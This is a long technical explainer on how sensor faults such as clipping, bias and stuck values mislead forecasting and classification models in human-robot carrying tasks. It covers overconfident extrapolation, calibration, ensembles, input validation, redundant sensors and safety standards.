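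Error varies much more by fault type than the average suggests. The table gives the RMSE relative to clean data. The first column averages nine models, including three that Brandt and colleagues had trained to withstand faults.

| Fault | All nine models | XGBoost | ModernTCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft clipping | 1.073 | 1.047 | 1.177 |
| Hard clipping | 1.134 | 1.089 | 1.327 |
| Outliers | 1.189 | 1.067 | 1.298 |
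| Scaling that grows over the window | 1.289 | 1.143 | 1.729 |
| Drift, curved | 1.451 | 1.338 | 1.863 |
| Scaling | 1.460 | 1.216 | 2.315 |
| Noise | 1.547 | 1.255 | 2.339 |
| Drift, straight | 1.552 | 1.396 | 2.148 |
| Bias | 1.809 | 1.548 | 2.978 |
| Stuck value | 1.922 | 1.634 | 3.238 |

A stuck value adds about twelve times as much error as soft clipping, in which the reading still follows 40% of any movement beyond the limit.

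### Rare peaks in an average score

Clipping is at the top of that table partly because of how the benchmark sets its severity. The limit is three standard deviations from the mean at severity 0 and moves steadily inwards as severity rises. If a channel's readings follow a normal distribution, clipping changes 2.4% of them at severity 0.25 and 13% at 0.5, so most readings stay correct across the lower half of the scale. At the top of the scale, the limit reaches the mean and the channel becomes a flat line, which is far harsher than most real saturation. The average of 1.134 therefore includes both settings that change almost nothing and settings that a working robot would rarely meet.

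The average over time also hides the peaks. Suppose that a force model normally makes errors of 1 N, and that 1% of its windows contain a push beyond the sensor's limit. If the error in those windows rises to 5 N, the overall RMSE is

√(0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 5²) ≈ 1.11 N.

A fivefold error in every window with a push beyond the limit produces a ratio of only 1.11, which is close to the benchmark's figure for hard clipping.

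Averaging over channels dilutes the effect further. The race-car recordings have 22 channels, so if clipping one channel doubles the error and clipping any of the others leaves it unchanged, the average error ratio is 1.05.

A low average error is an accurate summary when the peaks carry little information, as may be the case for air quality in a typical hour. For a robot in contact with a person, a more useful score would count only the windows in which the limit changed at least one reading, and would compare the error there with the error on clean data in the same windows. This would take little extra work, because both benchmarks publish their code and already include a clipping function.

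## Why a prediction can be wrong and still confident

A network computes its confidence from the same readings as its prediction, so one fault can corrupt both. Confidence can rise because the faulty readings are extreme, or stay high because they look normal.

### Confidence that grows with distance

Suppose that a small classifier on the carrying robot estimates the probability that the person wants to go faster. Its training data contained pushes of up to 30 N. It turns the force *x*, in newtons, into a score and the score into a probability:

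score = 0.2x − 4, probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

The classifier's probability that the person wants to speed up is 0.5 at 20 N, 0.88 at 30 N and 0.998 at 50 N. Every further 10 N multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The formula doesn't include the range of the training data. The same two constants could come from recordings that stopped at 25 N or ran to 60 N, and the probability at 50 N would be 0.998 either way. If the bar hits a door frame and the sensor reads 50 N, the classifier still gives a probability of 0.998 that the person wants to speed up.

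Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that much larger classifiers behave in the same way if they use ReLU, a common function that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The proof has four steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, the score of class *k* is a linear function of the input, vₖ · x + aₖ.
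2. Multiply an input *x* by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one never returns to it. Because there are finitely many, the path must end up in one region for good.
3. In that region the score of class *k* is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. In almost every direction one class has the steepest slope, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the leading class p = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−αgₗ + cₗ)), where gₗ is its lead in slope over class *l* and cₗ is a constant. As α grows, the sum goes to zero and *p* goes to 1.

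The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but a force sensor stops at its range and a pixel at full brightness, so in practice it matters how much an input must grow before confidence becomes high. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and 8.1, 9.9 and 28.1 for three networks that classify colour photographs. A reading of 50 N is about four times the carrying model's training limit of 12 N, so the theorem alone is not enough to predict what that model would do.

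Cutting the enlarged pixels back to the valid range still left at least 98.7% of the images with confidence above 95%. Capping a force reading at the training limit may therefore also leave confidence high.

Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on training examples, and each bump fades with distance. Far from the data, all scores are close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds an extra output class that receives most of the probability far from the data.

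Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, rescales the values inside a network to a fixed size, which also changes how the network extrapolates. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within bounds for any input, while networks without one can return arbitrarily large values. In their experiments with small networks, those without the layer continued the local trend at the edge of the data, and those with it soon levelled off. The prediction can still be confident, because a score that levels off at 8 gives a probability of 0.9997.

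### The drift towards an average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency in networks with many inputs. As images or texts became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best answer that a network could give without any input at all, meaning the value *c* that minimises the average training loss:

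c* = argmin (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ).

For a classifier, *c\** is the share of each class in the training data. For a model trained with squared-error loss, it is the mean of the training targets. For a model that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training targets, so a force forecast might drift to 4 ± 3 N.

Kang and colleagues found that a network's outputs tend to drift toward the average answer as its inputs become less familiar. They saw this on eight datasets, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. They trace it to the network's weights, which respond mainly to the few directions that training examples occupy. An unfamiliar input falls largely outside these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then consists mostly of the constants that each layer adds, which together come close to the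 average answer.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) accept both results, but for different settings. They expect a network with few inputs, no normalisation and an unbounded numerical output to continue its last trend, and one with many inputs, normalisation or class probabilities to drift towards a constant. They demonstrated the continuing trend with small networks that learned x² from values between −3 and 3. Above x = 3, a ReLU network roughly follows the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network with GELU, a smoother function common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

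Two of those conditions look weaker than the third. Kang and colleagues found similar drift with and without normalisation layers. Class probabilities cannot exceed 1, but that limit offers little protection, because the theorem on ReLU networks concerns a probability that goes to 1. The number of inputs and the kind of fault seem to matter more.

When Kang and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, the predictions of their age-estimation model drifted towards the average. When they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to wrong values, the predictions moved away from the average towards higher ages. They suspect that the model had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A fault that resembles a feature the network relies on can therefore strengthen the wrong answer.

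The evidence suggests roughly the following pattern for the carrying robot:

| Fault | Network | Likely output |
|---|---|---|
| Force reading of 50 N, four times the training limit | Small, without normalisation | Continues the last trend, often with rising confidence |
| The same reading | Transformer with layer normalisation | Levels off, possibly at a confident value |
| Camera image blurred by a dirty lens | Large image network | Drifts towards the average answer |
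| Bright specks from a damaged camera | Large image network | May move further from the average if the specks resemble a learned feature |

The average answer is also less cautious than it seems. If the person pushes with 80 N, a forecast of 4 ± 3 N is wrong by about 25 standard deviations. If 95% of the training windows belonged to the class "push forward", the average answer is "push forward" with 95% confidence. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant value arouses less suspicion than an off-scale one.

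Designers can choose a loss that makes a model act safely when its predictions drift towards their training averages. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each possible decision about an image: +1 for naming the correct class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming a class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a model that drifts towards the averages abstains. Their model abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. A carrying robot could be trained to stop in the same way, but this would work only for faults that cause the drift.

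### Error ranges computed from faulty readings

A predicted variance is one more output of the network, and training fits it only to recorded windows. Consider again the push that rises from 30 to 80 N in half a second, measured by a sensor with a 50 N limit. At 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds the true force is 50, 60 and 70 N, but the sensor returns 50 N each time. Suppose that the network has learned that steady forces are easier to forecast than changing ones, roughly as

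σ = 2 + 0.1 × (rate of change in N per second).

The plateau in the clipped readings lowers the forecast and narrows its range. With the true readings, the rate is 100 N per second and the forecast for the next sample is 80 ± 12 N. With the clipped readings, the rate is zero and the forecast is 50 ± 2 N, which would be right for a push that had settled. The true force is 80 N, 15 standard deviations above the clipped forecast. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a miss that large is about 1 in 10⁵⁰.

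Outside the training range, a network's predicted standard deviation, σ, can depend on a faint trend inside that range. Many networks return log σ because σ must be positive. Suppose that σ was 2 N for pushes of 5 N and 1.5 N for pushes of 12 N, because people push more evenly when they push harder. If the network extends log σ in a straight line, σ is 0.3 N at 50 N. If σ had instead risen from 1.5 N to 2 N, it would be 9.5 N at 50 N. Both trends are small enough to come from chance differences between recordings.

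The drift towards the average answer makes confident errors less likely. Kang and colleagues found that predicted variance rose as their images became noisier or more rotated, because it moved towards the variance of all targets, which is larger than the variance around a good forecast. The drift does not help with the plateau from a saturated force sensor, because flat stretches of force are common in training and only the plateau's level is unusual.

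*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of corrupted input. Some still contain the answer, and a better model could extract it. Others contain less information about the answer, so no model can be accurate and the only right response is lower confidence. A clipped reading is the second kind, though it still sets a lower bound on the force. A good forecast on the plateau would be a wide range that starts near 50 N and extends upwards, which a symmetrical distribution defined by a mean and variance cannot represent.

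### Ordinary readings with a new meaning

An in-range fault changes p(y | x) while the readings still look normal, so even perfect calibration on the training data no longer applies.

The loss of coverage is easy to calculate. Suppose that a forecast has normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, that its 95% ranges are exactly right with a healthy sensor, and that a bias *b* passes straight into the forecast. The share of true values inside the 95% range then becomes

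Φ(1.96 − b/σ) − Φ(−1.96 − b/σ),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal value falls below *z*. For a bias of 3 N:

| Typical forecast error σ | True values inside the "95%" range |
|---|---|
| 6 N | 92% |
| 3 N | 83% |
| 1.5 N | 48% |
| 1 N | 15% |
| 0.5 N | 0.003% |

For the same bias, the most precise model has the least reliable stated ranges. Better training data or a larger network would improve forecasts on healthy data, but would also reduce σ and so make the stated ranges less reliable under this fault.

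A model that never met a faulty sensor also lacks any allowance for one. Its confidence answers the question "how likely is this, given a working sensor?", while the robot needs the probability with the chance of a fault included. Suppose that a classifier gives "push forward" a probability of 0.998 and that this is correct for a working sensor. Suppose also that 1% of readings like this one come from a faulty sensor that carries no information, in which case the answer is right one time in three. The correct probability is then

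0.99 × 0.998 + 0.01 × 0.333 ≈ 0.991.

The chance of error is 0.9%, more than four times the stated 0.2%. If a sensor fails this way 1% of the time, its readings alone can't justify confidence much above 99%, however clear they look.

### Ensembles that agree on the same mistake

An ensemble is a group of networks that a designer trains separately on the same data, usually from different random starting values. The average of their forecasts μₘ is often more accurate than a single one, and their disagreement adds to the stated uncertainty:

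total variance = average of σₘ² + variance of μₘ.

Disagreement between networks is a useful sign that an input is unfamiliar when the training data leave the networks free to differ. If five networks agree at 12 N but continue beyond it with slopes of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, their forecasts at 50 N run from 38.6 to 61.4 N, with a standard deviation of 8.5 N. The disagreement grows as the force moves further beyond 12 N.

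Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble does not reveal an error whose cause they share. Each network's error has a part common to all of them and a part of its own. Averaging the forecasts shrinks only the individual part, and disagreement measures only that part. When a saturated force sensor gives a flat, clipped signal, for example, five networks might forecast 49.6, 50.3, 50.1, 49.8 and 50.2 N while the true force is 80 N. Their disagreement of 0.3 N raises the total standard deviation only from 2 N to 2.02 N. All five received the same clipped window and learned from the same recordings that a flat force means a steady push.

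A designer cannot always identify a candidate model that extrapolates well. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) includes a proof that, when noise dominates, no test on familiar data can tell the candidates apart. Rocha and colleagues also ran a test with a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. The exact rule, recovered from the training data, settled 56.3% of the questions about distant points. Ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on those questions.

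The case for ensembles rests largely on an older study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). The study compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data, with the images distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate and best calibrated under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

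Newer results are less encouraging. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a satellite image into a list of features for another model to classify. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Their main measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin:

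ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy − confidence|.

On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and the calibration error was about 0.04. Clouds at the third of five strengths cut accuracy to 0.34. The calibration error rose to 0.40 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 0.24 for general-purpose ones. Sensor noise of the same strength cut accuracy to 0.15, and nearly every model became overconfident.

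Ensembles of five reduced the calibration error under medium cloud, but much of it remained, and results varied between encoders. With the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble reduced the error by 0.026 at the third cloud strength and increased it by 0.027 at the fifth. The five members had little room to disagree because they shared one frozen encoder and differed only in the final layer. Separate full networks might do better but would need more computing.

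The same study checked whether confidence falls as images are damaged, and found that it barely did for satellite encoders. Their internal features changed less under corruption than those of general-purpose encoders, and the correlation between feature change and confidence was only −0.07, against −0.17 for the general-purpose encoders. Lehmann and colleagues treat the link between stable features and overconfidence as a hypothesis, since one encoder, Panopticon, also had stable features but was the least overconfident of all. In about 10% of the test predictions, the features changed more than average, but the model was more than 90% confident and wrong. As the damage increased, discarding the least confident tenth of predictions stopped improving accuracy.

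### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the standard remedy for overconfidence. It divides all of a classifier's scores zⱼ by one number T before the softmax, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σ exp(zᵢ / T).

A designer fits the temperature T on held-out examples by minimising −Σ log p(correct answer). If T is above 1, all confidences fall. The order of the answers never changes, so accuracy stays the same. If a two-class model's predictions have 95% confidence but are right only 85% of the time, a temperature of 1.7 lowers their confidence to 85%.

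Training often leaves a network poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer mistakes, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective of the simple remedies.

Temperature scaling cannot distinguish a good input from a bad one, because T is the same for both. In the force classifier above, a temperature of 1.7 lowers the probability at 50 N from 0.998 to 0.97, but at 80 N it is back up to 0.999. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when the scores are divided by a constant, since the input only has to be further away to get the same confidence. The equivalent for a predicted range is to multiply every σ by one constant. That constant would have to be nearly 8 to bring the true 80 N inside the 95% range of the forecast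 of 50 ± 2 N, and it would widen the range of every ordinary forecast by the same factor.

Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration on held-out data does not carry over to distorted data, and recent tests support this. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests under medium cloud, temperature scaling changed the calibration error of satellite encoders from 0.400 to 0.403 and of general-purpose encoders from 0.241 to 0.251. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that such corrections improve calibration at the two mildest levels of image corruption but can worsen it under severe shifts. This can happen when a model is too cautious on familiar data, because the fitted temperature is then below 1 and raises confidence on all inputs, including those where it was already too high.

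Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a method that returns a distribution over possible functions. This roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The larger error on clean images is a serious drawback for a robot whose sensors work most of the time.

Another approach gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new conditions. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this requires that p(y | x) has stayed the same and that the original data cover the new inputs. A 3 N bias changes p(y | x), and a reading of 50 N falls outside the original data if the training forces stopped at 12 N.

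### Robot models that fail steadily

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, with a black rectangle covering part of its camera image. The model completed 57 of 100 simulated episodes without the rectangle and 17 of 100 with it. To measure the model's confidence in its actions, they shifted each image slightly in several random ways and calculated how much the resulting actions varied.

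This variation did not pick out the 15 steps before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.496, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Within failed episodes, the actions were about as stable just before the failure as they were earlier. The measure tests one model's sensitivity to small changes, so it gives no direct evidence about ensembles. The experiment also used a single random seed. It is hard to explain why the robot never failed in 100 episodes with the colours altered, although it failed in 43 with an undisturbed view. This casts some doubt on how the software recorded failures.

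*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of failure in robots that plan several actions at a time. Some robots contradict their own earlier plans, and comparing overlapping plans reveals this. Others consistently carry out a wrong plan, for instance by placing an object in the wrong spot. Comparing plans misses these failures because the plans agree, so Agia and colleagues use a separate model that analyses video of the robot to find them.

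Comparable tests of forecasting models appear scarce. SensorFault-Bench and MuViS-C could fill part of the gap if they also reported how often the true value falls inside a model's predicted range under each fault. The closest recent evidence comes from weather data.

### Corrections accepted on impossible weather

Evapotranspiration is the water a field loses through evaporation and through its plants. The OpenET system estimates it from satellite data. In *When Should a Satellite Estimate Be Changed?*, Trotta (2026) used 16,366 measurements from instrument towers at 151 stations to study when a neural network should correct that estimate. The network receives the OpenET estimate *o*, the season, temperature, wind, the dryness of the air and a standard evapotranspiration figure calculated from the weather, and it returns a correction *g*.

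A second model, the selector, decides whether to apply the correction. The benefit of a correction, when the tower measures *y*, is

D = |y − o| − |y − o − g|,

which is positive if the correction brings the estimate closer to the measurement. A selector called Gain predicts D with boosted trees and accepts the correction if the result is above zero. Its inputs include the size of the correction, the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, and the distance between the present input and the nearest training examples. If Gain rejects the correction, the system returns the original OpenET estimate.

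One station, manilacotton, had 32 records that broke basic physical rules for weather data. In an exploratory run with an ensemble of three networks that had not trained on this station, Gain accepted all 32 corrections. It predicted an average benefit of 0.83 mm of water a day, but the average error rose from 1.1 to 22.7 mm a day.

The ensemble's members disagreed by 39.4 mm a day on the mistaken prediction, while 95% of the disagreements in the data used to set up the selector were below 0.37 mm a day. The corrections averaged 22 mm a day, against a 95% limit of 1.17. Both figures were inputs to Gain, which still predicted a benefit, probably because boosted trees treat any value beyond their training range like the most extreme value within it. This protects them from extreme sensor readings, but here it may have kept Gain from registering how extreme the two figures were.

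Trotta also tested SupportGain, which adds a rule that rejects a correction if the average distance to the five nearest training examples is above the 95% limit. The rule rejected all 32 corrections.

The failure comes from only one station. Trotta examined 133 other records that broke physical rules, from 21 stations in 17 groups of neighbouring sites. SupportGain did better than Gain in only two groups, and the uncorrected OpenET estimates had a lower average error than either selector. A broken rule also does not prove that a sensor was faulty. On clean data at stations outside the training set, the difference between the two selectors was 0.006 mm a day, too small to distinguish from zero.

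Artificial errors produced clearer differences. Trotta multiplied the wind speed by 3.6, as happens when software confuses metres per second with kilometres per hour. SupportGain's error was then 0.148 mm a day lower than Gain's, but it accepted only 9.3% of corrections, compared with 51.8%, so most of the protection came from not using the network. Trotta also trained a version of Gain on weather records with random faults. In an earlier set of tests with the wind multiplied by ten, its average error was 0.862 mm a day, compared with 1.242 for the original Gain and 0.853 for SupportGain.

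## Checking readings and using redundant sensors

Trotta's selector accepted every harmful correction on the 32 weather records from manilacotton. Those records broke physical rules that a few lines of code can test. Input validation applies such rules to readings before a model uses them. It needs no examples of faults, and it can check raw values before zeroing, averaging, smoothing or normalisation hides signs of a fault.

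### Six checks in order

Software on the carrying robot could run six checks on each new reading. The table applies them to two earlier examples, the push whose reading clips at 50 N and the hidden wrist, which could be reported as zeros, an invented position, another person's wrist or a stale value. The limits are illustrative.

| Check | Reject the reading if | Clipped push | Hidden wrist | Faults it misses |
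|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Status | The sensor raised an error flag since the last reading, or the keypoint's score is below 0.5 | Catches it | Catches the zeros | Bias, drift, confident pose errors |
| 2. Range | The force is beyond ±49 N, or the forearm is longer than 35 cm | Catches it | Catches the zeros and usually the other person's wrist | Every in-range fault |
| 3. Rate of change | The force moves by more than 20 N, or the wrist by more than 30 cm, in 0.1 s | Misses it | Catches the zeros and the other person's wrist | Bias, slow drift, stuck values |
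| 4. Flat line and noise | Several readings in a row are identical, or the noise is far from its usual level | Catches it late | Catches the stale value | Bias, slow drift |
| 5. Age | The reading is more than 0.15 s old | Misses it | Catches the stale value if it keeps its original time | Wrong values with a fresh time stamp |
| 6. Physics | The force or position disagrees with an estimate from other data | Catches the peak | Catches all four, two of them late | Errors smaller than the tolerance |

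The order of the checks matters because some of them compare a reading with an earlier one. If a spike that failed the range check were still used as the reference for the rate check, the next good reading would look like a jump.

On a six-axis sensor, the range check has to run on the raw gauge values, before software computes forces from them or subtracts a stored offset.

A rate check on its own forgives too easily. In the earlier example, the wrist is at 0.45 metres when the load hides it, and the estimator then returns another person's wrist at 1.05, 1.06 and 1.08 metres. A program that compares each value only with the one before it rejects the first jump and accepts the rest. Comparing with the last accepted value is better:

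|xₜ − x_last| ≤ v · (t − t_last),

where v is the highest plausible speed. But the allowance grows while the program waits. With v at 3 metres per second, it is 0.3 metres after one sample, 0.6 after two and 0.9 after three, so the program accepts the wrong wrist 0.3 seconds after it last saw the right one. Before it accepts a new track, it should therefore also require a plausible arm.

Requiring more identical readings gives the flat-line check fewer false alarms but makes it slower to detect a fault. Suppose the readings have a resolution of 0.1 N and a healthy sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 N. Under a constant load, five successive readings agree by chance about once in 7,000 tries, which at ten readings a second means a false alarm roughly every 12 minutes. Requiring seven identical readings reduces this to one in 13 hours. But the clipped push produces exactly seven,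 so the alarm comes at 0.8 seconds, when the push is back at 50 N and the reading is correct again. The check works much better on the sensor's raw samples. At 1,000 samples a second, a run of ten takes a hundredth of a second and would occur by chance less than once in two days, if the noise is independent from sample to sample.

The age check works only if the time stamps are accurate. A tracker that repeats the wrist's last position may stamp each copy with the current time, and a force reading that waits 0.3 seconds in a queue may be stamped only on arrival. Both then pass the check. The stamp should record when the camera took the image or the sensor took the sample.

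After the checks, the software gives the model a validity mask, a list that marks each input as usable or not. *CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a robot arm with two touch pads on its gripper and a camera on its wrist. The mask has an entry for each of the three, and a 0 means that the input is missing, so the model can distinguish a missing pad from a working pad that is touching nothing. Jin and colleagues also track whether each recorded reading is stale or unreliable, and leave uncertain stretches out of the training targets.

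A clipped force reading needs a third mark, separate from valid and missing, because it still gives a lower bound on the force. A mask helps only if the model has learned what it means by training with missing inputs. The designer must also decide what happens when an essential input disappears. The carrying robot can keep forecasting from force if it loses the wrist position, but if it loses the force reading, its ordinary controller also has no input, and the safe response is to slow down and stop.

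### Physics as a second source

The sixth check compares a reading with a second estimate of the same quantity. The difference is called a residual. For the push, the robot's own motors can supply the estimate. If M is the robot's mass, a its acceleration and D the forward force from its wheels, Newton's second law gives

push = M·a − D.

If a 60 kg robot accelerates at 0.2 metres per second squared while its motors hold it back with 68 N, the push on it is 60 × 0.2 + 68 = 80 N. The clipped sensor shows 50 N, so the residual is 50 − 80 = −30 N.

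The estimate also has errors. If friction makes D uncertain by 5 N, and an uncertainty of 0.1 metres per second squared in the acceleration contributes 6 N, the combined uncertainty is 7.8 N. Setting the alarm limit at three times that, 23 N, keeps false alarms rare. During the example push, the clipped readings are too low by 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10 N, so only the reading at the peak triggers the alarm.

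A bias of 3 N is far too small for this check to detect. Averaging over several minutes would remove the random part of the uncertainty but not a constant error in the friction estimate. Bias is easier to find when the robot is standing still and nobody is touching the bar, because the sensor should then show only the known load.

The robot can use geometry for a similar check on the wrist. It holds one end of the bar, so it can calculate where the other end is, and the partner's wrist should be close to that point. The invented positions in the earlier example are 4, 10 and 14 centimetres from the true ones, so a tolerance of 12 centimetres catches only the last. None of the other five checks catches any of them. This check assumes that the person is still holding the bar. If the person lets go, a correct wrist position looks like a fault, at a moment when the robot needs to know where the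 hand is.

### Duplicate sensors and voting

A residual shows that two sources disagree, but not which of them is wrong. With three sources, a system can take a vote, usually by using the median. If three force sensors carry the same load and return 50, 80 and 79 N, the median is 79 N. The average would be 69.7 N, because the saturated sensor pulls it down. If all three sensors have a 50 N range, they all return 50 N under that load, and their agreement makes a reading that is about 30 N too low look trustworthy.

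When identical force sensors saturate together, the failure has a shared cause. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of such failures with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each sensor's failures hits all the sensors at once. Suppose three sensors vote by majority, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a shift. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail and defeat the vote is about 1 in 330,000. If 5% of the failures are shared, that chance rises to about 1 in 19,000. Practically all saturation failures are shared among identical sensors, so the extra sensors don't protect against them.

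Using sensors with different ranges solves this problem. If one 50 N sensor were mounted in line with two 500 N ones, a push of about 80 N would produce readings of 50, 80 and 79 N, with a median of 79 N. The median loses some accuracy in ordinary use. At a 30 N push, the precise sensor might read 30.1 N and the coarse ones 33 and 34 N, giving a median of 33 N. It is better to rely on the small sensor up to about 45 N and on the large ones above that.

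Two sensors are enough to identify a faulty reading if the fault is recognisable. If they read 50 and 80 N and one of those values is its sensor's known limit, the software can discard that reading. Sensors with different ranges can still fail together if they share a power supply, a mounting bolt or a wrong calibration file. Similarly, a table that hides the partner's wrist from one camera on the robot's chest will also hide it from another beside it, but usually not from one on the ceiling.

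### What safety standards ask for

The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), contains a clause on detecting failures and faults in a robot's safety functions. It also covers hand-guided control, monitoring of speed and distance, and limits on power and force, which are three ways for a robot to work close to people. ISO left out the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be validated as collaborative. Certifying an arm therefore does not validate a carrying task that adds a bar, a wrist sensor and a forecasting model. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not cover a carrying robot in a home.

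Earlier versions of the standard required safety-related controls to meet "performance level d", meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and "category 3", meaning that a single fault does not disable the function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition largely replaces this blanket rule with a default level for each safety function, which designers may depart from after a fuller risk assessment. The default is level d for a protective stop and for reduced speed, and the lower level c for an emergency stop. The standards have been harmonised in the European Union since September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

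Performance levels limit how often the parts of a safety function fail. Three force sensors that clip at 50 N under an 80 N push have not failed in that sense, so the designer has to find the problem in the risk assessment. Limits on robot movement do not catch every sensor fault either. The force sensor stuck at 4.1 N made the carrying robot move forward at about 200 millimetres per second, which is within the reduced-speed function's limit of 250.

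Rules for automated road vehicles are newer and less specific. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft set no numerical performance limits and prescribed no technology. According to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

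GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a late amendment, proposed on 10 June, that deals more directly with sensor faults. It covers how a system responds to failures, for example through a fallback mode, redundancy, "diversity of systems" or the removal of automated functions. A related regulation on vehicle approval is still pending. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless enough countries object.

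Driver-assistance systems have a human as their backup. Under United Nations rules for such systems, the driver remains responsible and must permanently monitor both the surroundings and the system. The driver is in effect a redundant sensor of a different kind, but as with other redundant sensors, the same conditions can impair both driver and camera. Fog, glare and dust, the conditions in the American evaluation of Tesla's system, also impair human sight.

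### A different sense

A sensor that works on another physical principle is less likely to fail for the same reason. Zechmair, Bornet and Morel (2024), in *Multimodal Visual-haptic pose estimation in the presence of transient occlusion*, combined a camera with capacitive sensors on the outside of a robot. These sensors respond to living tissue nearby. A modified Luenberger observer merges the two sources. In its basic form, an observer predicts the next state from a model of the movement and then corrects the prediction by a share of the difference from each measurement:

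new estimate = prediction + L · (measurement − predicted measurement).

The gain L sets how much each sensor affects the estimate. The two sensors together tracked a person's forearm better under varying levels of occlusion than either did alone.

Erickson, Clever and colleagues (2019), in *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing*, used capacitance to find an arm inside a sleeve, where a camera cannot see it. Their sensor has six 3-centimetre squares of copper foil on a tool that the robot holds. A network uses half a second of readings to estimate the sideways and vertical distance to the limb and two angles. They trained it on about 630,000 examples from one person, and the robot then dressed other people, even when they moved their arms. Unlike the sleeve-pulling robot of Sun and colleagues, this method does not need to assume that the person keeps still.

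The method has a short range, since the training positions were at most 15 centimetres above the limb. It also gives no position along the limb, because the sensor's readings are much the same at every point. On the carrying robot, the partner's hands are at the far end of the bar, so the foil would have to be on the bar. It could then detect a nearby hand, but would need further information to identify whose hand it is.

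### Detect, Reject, Correct

A robot could also learn how its sensors' readings relate to one another and use working sensors in place of a faulty one. The main early test of this idea is *Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020), in which a simulated robot arm pushed a square peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. The robot received a colour image, a depth image, the last 32 readings of a wrist force sensor, and the position and speed of its hand.

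For each input, a network produces an estimate of a shared 128-number description of the situation, with a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for each number. The estimates combine as a product of normal distributions:

1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ², μ = σ² · Σ μᵢ/σᵢ².

Precise estimates count for more, and the software can leave out a sensor by dropping its terms from the sums. The method has three steps:

1. **Detect.** The model reconstructs each input from the shared description. If an input differs strongly from its reconstruction, the software treats the sensor as faulty. This is a learned novelty score. If several inputs look wrong, the software picks the one whose error is most unusual compared with the training data.
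2. **Reject.** The software discards that input entirely.
3. **Correct.** It recomputes the shared description from the remaining inputs and passes it to the policy that moves the arm.

During training, Lee and colleagues removed one of the three sensor inputs at each step and penalized the squared distance, ‖z − z′‖², between the representation computed from all three inputs and the one computed from the remaining two. The policy therefore receives nearly the same numbers whether or not a sensor is missing.

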